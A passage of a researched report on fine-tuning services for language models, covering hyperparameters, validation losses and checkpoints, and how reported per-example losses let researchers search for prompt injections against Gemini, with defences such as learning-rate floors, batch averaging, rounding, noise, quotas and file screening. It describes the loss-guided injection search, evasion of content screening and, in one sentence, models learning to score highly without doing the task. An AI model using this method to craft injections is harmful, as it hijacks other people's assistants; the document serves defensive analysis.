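Without checkpoints, the curve would still show that epoch three was best, but the developer would have to train again for three epochs, seven in total instead of four. Without the curve or checkpoints, they could run separate jobs of one, two, three and four epochs, ten in total, and test all four models. It would be cheaper to train one epoch at a time, starting each job from the previous job's model, which OpenAI allows. This takes only four epochs, but the developer has to submit four jobs and test after each one.

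OpenAI's early fine-tuning customers had no way to extract the version of a model that had done best on the validation set, according to a reply in *How to save snapshots while fine-tuning?*, a thread on its forum. The reply said they could control only the number of epochs and the training file. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) announced a checkpoint for every epoch, which OpenAI said would reduce the need to retrain after overfitting. OpenAI also began calculating validation loss and accuracy over the whole validation file instead of a sampled batch. When each reading comes from a different small batch, a rise of 0.02 in loss may only mean that the latest batch was harder.

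Even an accurate validation loss is only an indirect measure of how well the model does the developer's task. It can rise when the model makes no more mistakes than before but has become more confident in the few it makes. OpenAI therefore tells customers to set up tests of the actual task before they pay for any fine-tuning. Google Cloud has a preview feature that can run such a test automatically after a tuning job. OpenAI's own testing product was due to close on 30 November 2026, according to its deprecations page, so its customers need other tools.

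### Finding bad examples

Per-example losses can help a developer find mistakes in the training file. For example, an insurer might have 2,000 labelled claims, including a burst pipe mistakenly filed under "theft". The model gives most labels a probability of about 0.9, for a loss of 0.11, but it gives "theft" only 0.02 for this claim, for a loss of 3.91. The insurer can sort the claims by loss and read the 50 with the highest losses instead of all 2,000.

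The average loss over a batch is much less useful for finding a wrong label. In a batch of 32 claims, the wrong label raises the average from 0.11 to 0.22, which shows that something is odd but not which claim is responsible.

The method works best early in training, because a model trained on a wrong label several times will learn it, and the loss will fall. A correct but unusual claim can also have a high loss, so a person still has to check. When the answers are short labels, the developer can get much of the same benefit by having the model classify every claim and reading those where its label differs from the one in the file. This doesn't require losses, but it is harder with long written answers, where two good replies may share few words.

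When a tuned model has faults, OpenAI advises developers to look for the cause in their training examples, which doesn't require losses either. For example, a model that offers to schedule meetings when it can't may have learned to do so from some of the examples. If 60% of the training answers are refusals but only 5% of answers should be in real use, the model will probably refuse too often.

### How much the settings matter

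The best evidence on settings comes from open models, where researchers can choose any learning rate. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, on mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems the tuned models solved, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
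|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 9.8% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.00011 | 18.4% | 15.7% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 20.0% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| 0.00063 | 18.0% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.0011 | 11.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| 0.002 | 1.5% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| 0.0063 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a batch size of 64, the lowest learning rate in the table gave a third of the best result, and the highest produced a model that solved nothing. The best rate also rose with the batch size. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which makes larger steps safer, and larger steps are needed because each epoch has fewer of them. At its best learning rate, each of the three batch sizes scored between 20.0% and 20.5%. Lee and colleagues therefore advise developers with little money to fix the batch size at a small or medium value and concentrate on tuning the learning rate.

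Researchers themselves often skip tuning the learning rate. Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA and its variants used a single fixed rate. When they tuned the rate separately for ordinary LoRA and nine variants claimed to be better, all ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage points of one another on the open model Qwen3-0.6B.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, give batch size more importance. They tuned the open model Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples. Even with the best learning rate they found for each batch size, the choice of batch size changed accuracy by more than ten points. Very large batches may account for much of the disagreement, since Lee and colleagues also found that the best achievable result starts to fall when batches get too large. In a single epoch of 100,000 examples, a batch size of 16 allows 6,250 updates, while a batch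 size of 512 allows only about 195. The smaller number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and Lee found that batch size still mattered when they kept the number of updates the same.

They also found that the best batch size depended on the amount of data, but hardly at all on the size of the model or the adapter. A developer could therefore look for a good batch size on a small, cheap model, as long as they use the full dataset. Microsoft's default fits this pattern by setting the batch size to 0.2% of the number of examples, up to 256, so a file of 10,000 examples gets batches of 20.

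LoRA adapters also need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared the two methods on 14 open models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times higher. Anecdotal evidence suggests the factor may be closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. Developers often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA, according to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*. In the Gemma experiment with batches of 64, training at a tenth of the best rate gave 13.2% instead of 20.5%.

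Studies differ on whether developers have to search for a new learning rate when they change the adapter's size, measured by its rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* describes the best rate as shifting with rank, which forces slow trial and error. Thinking Machines found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. The findings may differ because Thinking Machines divided the adapter's output by its rank, which largely cancels the effect of size.

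These results probably overstate what a customer of a closed service gains from tuning the learning rate. The researchers started from raw rates spanning several orders of magnitude, while a customer starts from a rate the provider has already chosen for its own model and method. The accuracy results for different learning rates and batch sizes also come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, and nobody outside the providers can repeat those experiments as freely on a closed model.

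Chance also affects comparisons between settings. At the best setting for batches of 64, the three runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a developer who ran each setting once could not reliably tell 20.5% from 19.8%. Using the same seed for both jobs helps because the random choices are then the same, and more of the difference comes from the setting. Microsoft says that the same seed and settings should give the same result, with rare exceptions. But which setting does better may depend on the seed, so a close comparison is worth repeating with several seeds.

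### Ordinary customers and researchers

Most customers don't need to search for the best settings. Google Cloud recommends leaving every hyperparameter at its default for the first job, and the sample code in *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* marks them as advanced options best left unset. OpenAI also recommends starting with its defaults. It suggests adding one or two epochs if the model doesn't follow the examples closely enough, and removing one or two if the answers become too alike. A developer can spot both problems by reading the model's answers.

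The job-search company Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write explanations of its job recommendations. OpenAI reports that this shortened the prompts by 80% and helped Indeed go from under a million messages a month to about 20 million. For practical work like this, sensible defaults, a validation loss for each epoch, checkpoints and a modest range of learning rates are usually enough. Microsoft suggests trying learning-rate multipliers between 0.02 and 0.2, a tenfold range. No provider recommends a learning rate anywhere near 10⁻¹³, where Gemini's losses stopped changing.

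Researchers who design new training methods need more. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes several answers to a problem and a grader scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score for that problem. Thinking Machines' experiments trained the model to increase

sum over tokens of (probability under the model being trained ÷ probability under the model that wrote the answer) × advantage

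The copy of the model that writes the answers can differ slightly from the copy in training. Developers correct for this by dividing the probability the training copy gives each token by the probability the writing copy gave it. If the writing copy gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the training copy gives it 0.5, the token counts 1.25 times as much. A researcher who writes this calculation needs both probabilities for every token and can't get them from the average loss over a batch.

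Researchers also use losses to compare methods. Thinking Machines measured loss instead of grading sampled answers because loss gave cleaner results. If a model gets half of 200 test questions right, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points from chance alone, which would hide most of the differences between LoRA variants. A loss uses the probability of every token, so it can reveal smaller differences.

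Customers who want to use reinforcement learning but not redesign it don't need per-token probabilities if the provider runs the calculation. But they need to see what the grader rewards, because a model can learn to get high scores without doing the task well. Microsoft now shows customers the prompts, answers and grades at each checkpoint, so they can stop a faulty job before it wastes much money.

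In 2024, OpenAI offered assisted fine-tuning to companies that fall between the two groups. Its engineers worked with the customer and could use hyperparameters and training methods that the ordinary interface didn't include. Researchers who want to write the whole training loop can use a service such as Tinker if an open-weight model meets their needs. The few researchers who need per-token outputs from a closed model are the hardest to serve, because they are asking for the same information as an attacker.

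## Limiting settings and reported metrics

The attack on Gemini relied on a learning rate close to zero and a separate loss for each example. Few honest customers need either, and Google restricted both. Providers can also change the order of the metrics they report, make them less precise, average them over more examples, or stop reporting them. Some of these controls would inconvenience developers more than attackers.

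### Google's two limits

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate on the Gemini developer API from about 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻³ and the minimum batch size from 1 to 4. Google's explanation, quoted in their paper, was that the higher minimum learning rate would rule out tiny changes to the model and that batches of four would stop attackers from matching losses to individual inputs.

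At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the model changes as the job runs, so losses reported at different steps come from different versions of it. In the earlier illustration, each step at this rate lowers the loss by about 0.1. Seven steps lower it by about 0.7, as much as the better prompt did in the three-token example. This is a serious problem for an attacker whose trial texts all have the same desired answer. Each step trains the model to give that answer, so later texts get lower losses even if their wording is no better.

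A minimum learning rate must be fairly high to have this effect. If it were a hundredth of Google's minimum, each step in the illustration would change the loss by only 0.001, and the losses would again be close to the base model's.

Because the minimum batch size is four, the service reports one average loss for every four examples. If a better prompt lowers one example's loss by 0.69 and the other three losses stay the same, the average falls by only 0.17. In practice the other three losses vary too, and the average doesn't show which example caused a change.

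The simple search model described earlier gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. The gain per round is proportional to the correlation between the scores and the variants' true effects. If each score averages n unrelated examples, all with the same spread as the true effects, that correlation is 1/√n.

| Examples in each average | How a fall of 0.69 in one example appears | Correlation with any one example | Gain from choosing the best of ten averages |
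|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.54s |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.77s |
| 32 | 0.022 | 0.18 | 0.27s |
| 256 | 0.0027 | 0.06 | 0.10s |

By this estimate, batches of four halve the gain per round and use four times as many examples, so they slow a search but don't stop it. Google's claim that attackers could no longer match losses to inputs therefore seems too strong for the batch limit alone. The two limits together probably protect much better, because averaging over four examples doesn't remove the error from the model changing during the job.

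The paper doesn't report any attempt to repeat the attack under the new limits. Other researchers had little time to try, because the service lost its last tunable model in May 2025, less than two months after Google introduced the limits.

### Limits at other providers

In April 2025, Labunets and colleagues compared the settings that four tuning services accepted.

| Service | Minimum learning-rate setting | Random seed | Minimum batch size |
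|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini developer API | 10⁻³ (previously 10⁻⁴⁵) | Fixed by the service | 4 (previously 1) |
| Google, Vertex AI | 10⁻⁴⁵ | Fixed by the service | Set automatically |
| OpenAI | 10⁻⁵ (previously 10⁻³¹) | Chosen by the customer | 1 |
| Amazon, for an Anthropic model | 10⁻¹ | Fixed by the service | Set automatically |

The learning-rate figures aren't directly comparable. On the Gemini developer API, customers set the actual learning rate, but the figures for OpenAI and Amazon are multipliers on a rate that customers can't see. The Vertex AI figure may have been out of date, because authorisation errors kept the researchers from rechecking it in April.

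The attack needed a very low learning rate, a batch size of 1, and a seed that was fixed or set by the customer. Without a predictable seed, an attacker would not know which loss belonged to which text. The Gemini developer API and OpenAI's service both allowed all of this before they raised their minimums, and by April 2025 neither accepted the learning rates that the researchers had used. This blocked the original attack but doesn't prove that either service was safe from other versions.

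OpenAI raised its minimum multiplier around January 2025, while the researchers were testing GPT-4 models with values of 10⁻³¹ and below. They had not reported anything to OpenAI and did not know why it made the change. OpenAI may have noticed their unusual jobs or decided to reject values that no ordinary customer would use.

More recent documentation shows that some providers now leave customers little room to vary these settings. Amazon Web Services' reference page *Anthropic Claude 3 model customization hyperparameters* lists batch sizes from 4 to 256, with a default of 32. The 2025 comparison describes the batch size as automatic, so either Amazon changed the service or the researchers recorded the behavior when a customer doesn't set it. The learning-rate multiplier can range from 0.1 to 2, according to *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on the personal blog Barking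 Iguana. The post also gives 10 September 2026 as the end-of-life date for Claude 3 Haiku, the only Claude 3 model that Amazon lists as tunable, so these limits may soon be mostly of historical interest.

For its own Nova models, Amazon lets customers set the learning rate directly, but only between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The default is 10⁻⁵, according to AWS's *Selecting hyperparameters*. Customers can also set the number of epochs and how gradually training starts, but not the batch size.

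Google Cloud, which runs the Gemini tuning service that remains open, states no minimum for its learning-rate multiplier. The service may still enforce one, since providers don't always document their limits.

### What these limits cost developers

Google's April 2025 limits on the developer API would have affected some ordinary jobs. The sample job in Google's *Fine-tuning tutorial*, which teaches Gemini 1.5 Flash to reply to a number with the next one, uses a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 2. The limits required a larger batch size and a learning rate of at least 0.001. Google Cloud recommends lowering the learning rate if a model tuned on its own service overfits. A developer following the tutorial could not have done that, but could still have trained for fewer epochs.

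Lee and colleagues' results for the small open model Gemma-3-1B suggest that the harm done by a minimum learning rate depends on the batch size. A rate of 0.0011, close to Google's minimum, worked best with batches of 128, but with batches of 16 it cut the share of test problems solved from 20.0% to 11.7%. A developer held to a minimum of 0.001 could therefore have avoided nearly all of the loss by choosing larger batches. Gemini is a much larger model and its best rates may be quite different, so these figures illustrate how such a limit can do harm but don't measure how much harm Google's limit did.

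A minimum batch size of 4 is probably less of a burden. It mainly affects developers with small files, who get fewer updates per epoch. Microsoft's default of 0.2% of the number of examples gives a batch size of 1 for a file of 500 examples. Raising it to 4 would cut updates per epoch from 500 to 125. Developers could make up for this with more epochs or a higher learning rate, though finding the right combination might take another job or two.

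Amazon's range for Claude 3 seems wide enough for routine work. Anthropic's example code for tuning a Claude model on Amazon's platform uses a batch size of 4 and a multiplier of 1, both within that range. But published examples can't show how many customers needed other settings, and those customers may have switched to another service or given up on fine-tuning.

Labunets and colleagues argue that limits on settings make a tuning service less useful, but don't measure by how much, and published measurements are hard to find. Providers could estimate the loss by running a sample of real customers' tasks with and without each limit, then comparing the best resulting models and the number of jobs needed to produce them.

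### Shuffling the examples afresh

The old Gemini service shuffled training examples the same way for every job with the same number of examples. Once an attacker had worked out the order for jobs of one size, they could match losses to texts in all later jobs of that size. If the service had used a new random order for every job, an attacker who submitted 1,000 texts would have got 1,000 losses without knowing which text had the lowest.

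Labunets and colleagues considered this defence but rejected it without testing it. They argue that shuffling hides only which loss belongs to which text, and that an attacker could work this out in other ways.

Even so, fresh shuffling could make an attack much slower. In the study, each case took 90 jobs of 1,000 texts. If shuffling left an attacker with only ten usable losses per job, the same search would take 9,000 jobs. Jobs took from a few seconds to several minutes to start. At one minute each, an attacker running them one after another would spend over six days waiting for them to start. Running jobs in parallel would shorten this, so the protection would depend on how many jobs the provider allowed.

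Fresh shuffling would make little difference to most developers, because training already uses a random order. The main exception is developers who compare settings by running two jobs with the same seed, as OpenAI's customers can. They would have to repeat close comparisons more often. Developers who use per-example losses to find wrong labels could also no longer do so, unless the provider matched each loss to its example.

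### Rounding

Rounding metrics to hide small differences can hurt a developer more than an attacker. In the four-epoch example, the validation losses were 1.31, 1.24, 1.21 and 1.23. Rounded to one decimal place, they become 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2, so the developer can no longer see that epoch three was best.

Rounding the reported loss to one decimal place would barely hinder the attacker in the three-token example. The better prompt lowered the loss from 4.61 to 3.91, which the service would report as a fall from 4.6 to 3.9. Even if the service reported only whole numbers, the attacker would see the loss fall from 5 to 4.

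Rounding the reported loss affects developers and attackers differently. A developer compares average loss per token over many examples, where a difference of 0.02 can matter. An attacker looks at the total loss on one answer, which can change by much more from one prompt to another. Rounding would hide the small changes that help an attacker, but a search can make substantial progress using the large ones.

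The developer also gives up little in this example. Choosing epoch two or four instead of epoch three would lower the model's typical probability for a correct token by less than one percentage point. The developer could test the three checkpoints with tied losses on real questions to choose among them.

Rounding works better when the service also averages over many examples. With 256 examples, a fall of 0.69 in one example lowers the average by 0.0027. If the provider reports two decimal places, the rounded figure usually stays the same. A developer would lose little without the third decimal, because with 256 examples the change between epochs in the earlier example was already uncertain by about 0.013.

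Labunets and colleagues did not test rounding the reported losses. The losses they received for individual examples had five decimal places, such as 16.08243, which is far more precision than anyone needs to read a training curve.

### Adding noise

A provider could add random noise to each loss before reporting it. Labunets and colleagues did not test this either, but their attack shows that moderate noise isn't enough to stop it. Gemini's reported losses were still useful to the search even though they already contained errors.

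As a rough estimate from the search model, a provider would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 7 to reduce the correlation between the variants' true effects and their reported values to 0.1, assuming the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.7. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 would still leave a correlation of 0.71.

Noise on that scale would make a single training loss almost useless, but a developer could still see the trend. In the four-epoch example, training loss fell by 0.25 per token in each epoch after the first, or 12.5 per 50-token answer. If each step reports one noisy loss, averaging over 100 steps reduces the noise from 7 to 0.7, so the fall is still obvious.

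Adding noise would hurt developers who need the loss on each example. The insurer looking for a wrongly labelled claim relied on a difference of about 3.8 between losses, which noise of 7 would hide. Noise on validation losses would also make it harder to choose between epochs, so a provider might add it only to training losses.

A training curve combines many examples, so averaging reduces the effect of noise for the developer. An attacker can also reduce the effect of fresh noise by measuring the same text repeatedly and averaging the results. How much protection the noise gives therefore depends on how many measurements a customer can afford or the provider allows.

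### Reporting only validation averages

A provider could stop reporting the loss for each training step and give customers only the average loss over their whole validation file at the end of each epoch. Developers could still see whether the model was getting better at new examples and which epoch was best.

An attacker would learn far less if each job reported only four validation averages. Ninety jobs would then produce 360 numbers, compared with 90,000 losses for each case in the study. With validation files of 256 examples, the largest size Google Cloud accepts, the attacker could also infer very little about any one text from each average. In the search model, choosing the best of ten such averages gains about a sixteenth as much as choosing the best of ten separate losses.

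These figures assume that every average covers many unrelated examples. The customer supplies the validation file, so the provider would need to set a minimum size for it and check its contents. Even then, the averages would reveal a little about the model, and someone who ran enough jobs could learn more.

Developers would lose the detailed training curve, which helps explain why a validation loss isn't improving. The provider could restore most of that information by also reporting the average training loss for each epoch, as long as the training file was large enough.

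Customers with very little data would find this harder. Someone with 50 examples might not want to hold any back, and an average over ten held-out examples is too noisy to identify the best epoch. They could train on all their examples and judge the model by reading its answers. Google Cloud makes the validation file optional and shows only training metrics to customers who don't provide one.

Google Cloud still lists a training loss for each step among its metrics. Each loss covers a batch whose size Google chooses, so the protection depends partly on the batch size.

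The evidence that validation averages would be safe enough is arithmetic rather than experimental. The claim would be fairly easy to test by running the same search on an open model with exact losses, batch averages and validation averages, and comparing the success rates. Labunets and colleagues already ran a version of their search on the open model Gemma 2 9B to study how many trial texts it needed. The search worked well with 125 texts per round and gained little beyond 1,000, so a control that only limited the number of exact losses would have to reduce that number a great deal.

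### Reporting no metrics

Withholding every metric closes this channel. The closest test of this measure is the random-number control in the 2025 study, which used no information from the tuning service. The control's success rate was about 21 points lower than the full attack's on both models, so hiding all metrics is unlikely to reduce the attack's success rate by more than that.

This option places the greatest burden on developers. They would have to compare checkpoints by grading answers, and they would have few clues about what to change after a failed job. A provider could reduce the burden by using the losses itself to recommend a checkpoint, or to stop a job when validation loss began to rise. Most developers use the validation curve to make these decisions, and a recommendation of one epoch out of four would reveal very little about the base model. But developers would have to trust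 the provider's choice, and the epoch with the lowest loss isn't always the best at the actual task.

Keeping the loss calculation secret while still reporting the losses is much less effective. Labunets and colleagues accept that this secrecy can weaken an attack, but they used Gemini's losses without fully understanding them.

### Is the conflict fundamental?

Labunets and colleagues argue that usefulness and security fundamentally conflict in a fine-tuning service, because the metrics that help a developer train a model also help an attacker search for prompts. They think limits on settings are unlikely to work as a general solution, because developers need different learning rates for datasets of different sizes and small rates often make training more stable. They also point out that tuning services are expensive to run, so even a modest loss of usefulness could drive away customers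 and make a service uneconomic.

A low minimum learning rate still allows training that leaves the model almost unchanged, while a high one rules out rates that some honest customers need. But honest customers have no use for most of the range that Google once allowed. The lowest rate Amazon accepts for Nova is 10⁻⁶, and the losses in the Gemini experiment stopped changing at around 10⁻¹³. A provider can therefore forbid extremely low rates without restricting honest developers. Deciding how much higher to set the minimum is harder, because the model also changes slowly at the lowest rates that honest customers use.

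The conflict over metrics is much weaker for most customers. A developer choosing an epoch needs to know how the model performs on the whole validation file, while an attacker wants to know how it responds to one text. Averaging over more examples makes the result more reliable for the developer and less informative for the attacker. Most customers could probably manage with validation averages to two decimal places, a checkpoint for each epoch and a learning rate within about a factor of ten of the default. Google Cloud and AWS advise customers to start with the default settings anyway.

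The argument is strongest for researchers who need the probability of each token or the loss on each example. Numbers precise enough for their work are also precise enough for an attacker, and rounding or averaging them would make them useless to both. Developers who use individual losses to find bad training examples have a similar problem, though some could look for the model's wrong answers instead. To serve these customers, a provider must either accept the leak or limit detailed metrics to people it has reason to trust.

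The closure of two of these services doesn't settle the argument. Google says tuning on its developer API ended because the last tunable model was retired, and it asks developers whether fine-tuning matters to them. OpenAI's notice announcing the closure of its self-serve platform gives no reason. Either company may have decided that a tuning service wasn't worth its cost, but neither statement mentions leaked losses or customers leaving because of tighter limits.

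## Controlling who may fine-tune, how often and on what data

A provider can also restrict access to the service without changing its settings or metrics. Labunets and colleagues ran their attack through Google's standard developer interface and note that most vendors let anyone sign up as a developer. A provider could check who its customers are, limit how many jobs they run, or inspect their training files and the finished models. Some of these controls would do little about leaked losses.

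### How much a quota slows an attack

The researchers encountered no rate limit on tuning jobs. If Google had allowed only ten jobs a day, the 90 jobs for one injection would have taken nine days. That is about 14 times as long as the 15 hours the attack took on Gemini 1.0 Pro, and 3.6 times as long as the 60 hours it took on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The real delay would be somewhat shorter than nine days, because the search made most of its progress early. At two jobs per round, the 10 to 20 rounds that brought most of the improvement on Pro would take two to four days, and the 35 or so useful rounds on Flash would take seven days.

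A week's delay doesn't matter much to someone attacking a model that will stay in service for months, but it matters more to someone who wants to hijack questions about a document that people will read for only a few days.

Little public information exists on how many fine-tuning jobs an ordinary customer runs. In April 2024, the technology news site The Decoder reported OpenAI's statement that thousands of companies had trained hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023. Those figures are so round that the average could be anywhere from about 20 to about 450 models per company over seven and a half months, or between one every ten days and two a day. Many companies probably trained only one or two models, while a few trained them constantly.

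The table compares some invented but realistic projects with the attack.

| Work | Jobs | Time at ten jobs a day | Time at one job a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job with default settings and three adjustments | 4 | 1 day | 4 days |
| Five learning rates, each with three seeds | 15 | 2 days | 15 days |
| Five learning rates and three batch sizes, each combination with three seeds | 45 | 5 days | 45 days |
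| One injection, as in the 2025 study | 90 | 9 days | 90 days |
| All 40 injections against one model | 3,600 | 360 days | Almost 10 years |

A limit of ten fine-tuning jobs a day would hardly affect most developers, but it would only slow an attack on a single target. A limit of one job a day would delay an attacker by three months, but a developer who needs 15 jobs to compare five learning rates would also have to wait two weeks. A monthly allowance of 30 jobs would be a better compromise because the developer could run all 15 on the first day, while the attacker would have to wait about two months for the third month's allowance.

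Some honest customers would still need more jobs than a strict quota allows. A company that retrains a model every night for each of its five clients runs about 150 jobs a month, well above the number needed for one injection. A provider with a strict quota therefore needs a way for such customers to request a higher one.

### Why quotas depend on identity checks

A quota for each account limits a person only if that person has one account. Labunets and colleagues considered their attack easy to scale up, partly because an attacker could use several Google accounts with free trial credits. If the quota is the only obstacle,

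days needed = 90 ÷ (number of accounts × daily jobs per account)

An attacker with ten accounts, each allowed ten jobs a day, could submit all the jobs in 0.9 days, or about 22 hours. The jobs on Gemini 1.5 Flash took up to 60 hours, so the quota would no longer slow that attack.

Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, because each one requires a different passport or company registration. The provider also knows whom to ban or report if it discovers an attack. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, it required developers in its lower usage tiers, but not the highest, to verify their identities before using the model through its API. A fine-tuning service could do the same, which would spare established customers most of the trouble.

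An identity check doesn't show what a customer intends to do. The researchers who attacked Gemini worked at two American universities and would have passed almost any check. A criminal can also take over the account of a customer who has already passed.

Identity checks burden people who lack an accepted document or live in a country that the checking service doesn't cover. Students and hobbyists may be unwilling to give an AI company a copy of their passport just to try fine-tuning. The provider also has to protect identity documents that it didn't previously hold.

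A stricter provider could admit only registered organisations, or only those with a history of using the service. This would exclude independent developers and make it hard for new companies to get started. Everyone in an organisation might also have to share one quota, so a university class of 40 students could use up a monthly quota of 30 jobs in an afternoon.

### Prices

Google charged nothing for tuning at the time of the study, so price did not discourage repeated jobs. If each trial text, including the document and the answer, had 500 tokens, the 90,000 texts for one injection would total 45 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million training tokens, one injection would cost $225 and all 40 would cost $9,000.

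A developer with 500 examples of the same length who trains for three epochs uses 750,000 tokens, so each job costs $3.75 at that price. The attack would cost 60 times as much, or $225, which is still a small sum for an attacker with a valuable target. Raising the price per token would also penalise honest customers with a lot of data. One pass through 100,000 examples of this length costs $250, more than the attack.

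A fixed fee for each job would do more to discourage repeated jobs. A fee of $5 would add $450 to the cost of one injection, $20 to the four-job project and $225 to the 45-job comparison of settings.

Free allowances reduce the effect of any price. In 2024, OpenAI offered two million free training tokens a day for GPT-4o mini. That would cover four jobs a day, each with 1,000 texts of 500 tokens, or 90 jobs in 23 days. Ending such offers would mainly affect newcomers who don't yet know whether fine-tuning will help them.

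### Spotting an unusual series of jobs

Labunets and colleagues say that their tuning jobs, and the jobs' effects on Google, were indistinguishable from ordinary ones. That is believable for the load a single job placed on Google's machines, but less convincing for the whole series. The researchers submitted file after file of exactly 1,000 examples, trained for one epoch at a learning rate that no honest developer would use, and had no need for the tuned models afterwards. They did not test whether a system designed to detect this pattern would have caught them.

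Google and OpenAI now reject the lowest learning rates that the researchers used, so they can no longer detect an attacker by that setting. A provider could still look for many jobs of the same size, training files full of nearly identical examples, and tuned models that nobody uses. None of these signs proves an attack by itself, and an attacker who knows what the provider checks may avoid them.

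Attackers are probably rare, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag honest customers. Suppose 10 of a service's 10,000 customers are attackers, and a detector flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9 attackers and about 100 honest customers, so only about one flagged customer in twelve is an attacker.

Banning everyone the detector flags would therefore be unfair. The provider could instead withhold detailed metrics from those customers until a person has reviewed their jobs. Developers who compare settings systematically are the most likely to face this delay, because they repeatedly train on the same file and discard most of the results.

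### Screening training files

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it screened training files with its moderation tool and a second system that used GPT-4, CIO Dive reported. The screening was meant to find data that conflicted with OpenAI's safety standards and to preserve the model's safeguards. According to Labunets and colleagues, vendors' classifiers catch well-known prompt injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model break its rules.

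Screening is a reasonable defence against harmful training data, because the harm usually comes from the examples. Someone who wants a tuned model to help with fraud will normally include enough examples of helping with fraud to change its behaviour, which gives a classifier something to detect. This screening isn't reliable, though, and Labunets and colleagues cite earlier research that evaded it.

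An attacker can read the losses without making any lasting change to the model, so the training file can look harmless. It might contain a thousand versions of a question about a short program, each with the answer "10". That answer is wrong but breaks no content rule, and it does harm only if the attacker later tricks someone else's assistant into giving it. A filter for known injection phrases would catch some of the cases in the 2025 study, but Labunets and colleagues say that scanning can't always identify prompt injections.

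A provider could instead look for files full of near-identical examples, but many legitimate files are repetitive too, including OpenAI's own example file of weather questions. Insurance claims and customer-service tickets also share a lot of standard wording.

Content screening is hardest on customers whose work involves harmful text. A company that trains a model to recognise abuse or prompt injections needs examples of what it should detect, and a filter may reject the file that contains them. If the error message gives only the file's name, as OpenAI's sometimes does, the company has to guess which examples caused the rejection.

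### Testing the tuned model

Harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals, so some providers test the tuned model as well as the training data. Microsoft describes extra evaluation steps to detect harmful content in the training data and the tuned model's outputs in its March 2025 documentation covering GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It runs these evaluations in a private workspace dedicated to the customer.

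Such a test can keep a dangerous model out of use, but it comes too late to prevent a leak of losses. The customer may have been watching the losses throughout the job, as Google Cloud's customers can. An attacker's tuned model would also tend to pass, because it behaves almost exactly like the base model. Li and colleagues similarly found in experiments that a defence that worked at one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another stage. Those attacks change the model, so the results don't directly cover leaked losses.

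A provider could reduce the leak with a different test, withholding all metrics until the job ends and then comparing the tuned model with the base model. If training had changed almost nothing, the service would withhold the losses and return only advice to raise the learning rate. That advice would be enough for an honest beginner who had set the rate too low, and it would reveal very little to an attacker.

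This idea appears to be untested, and it has two drawbacks. Customers could no longer watch the curve and stop a failing job early. The provider would also have to decide how much change is enough, which is as hard as choosing a minimum learning rate.

### Monitoring and customers' privacy

A provider that screens files or looks for suspicious patterns has to process data that its customers may consider confidential. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can contain customers' prompts and the model's answers. Customers with especially sensitive data can apply for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep this content after processing a request.

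Misuse is harder to detect when the provider retains no customer data. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems for zero-data-retention customers judge each interaction separately, but some serious misuse is visible only across several interactions, for example when people coordinate through different accounts. A series of fine-tuning jobs poses the same problem, because each job may look innocent on its own.

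In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to deal with this. The customer's content stays either in storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search the content for patterns of misuse. If they find one, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and its severity but can't see the content. The customer receives the full alert and can share the content to appeal.

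OpenAI's table of data controls lists its fine-tuning interface as ineligible for Zero Data Retention, and the version of Zero Data Retention that includes Private Safety Processing excludes it too. The interface is also ineligible for a related option in which OpenAI keeps encrypted logs that its staff normally can't review. OpenAI therefore stores training files and job records until the customer deletes them. Customers approved for a third option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, can keep their content out of the abuse logs, but OpenAI still stores their files.

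The Indian Express pointed out that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle false positives. If the system were extended to tuning jobs and OpenAI's staff couldn't see the training files, they would struggle to tell an attack from an honest comparison of settings. A hospital flagged by mistake might have to choose between showing OpenAI its patients' records and losing access.

For ordinary requests, Anthropic required business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The Indian Express reported that only a small group of approved reviewers could read the data, and that Anthropic recorded every review in a log the reviewers couldn't alter. Companies with a lot of sensitive data were still reportedly uneasy about the policy.

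A provider can enforce a quota by counting jobs, without reading any customer content. It can also spot many unusual series of jobs from their settings, their file sizes and whether anyone uses the tuned models. Screening the text of training files intrudes much more on privacy and is one of the weaker defences against leaked losses.

### Wider access for vetted customers

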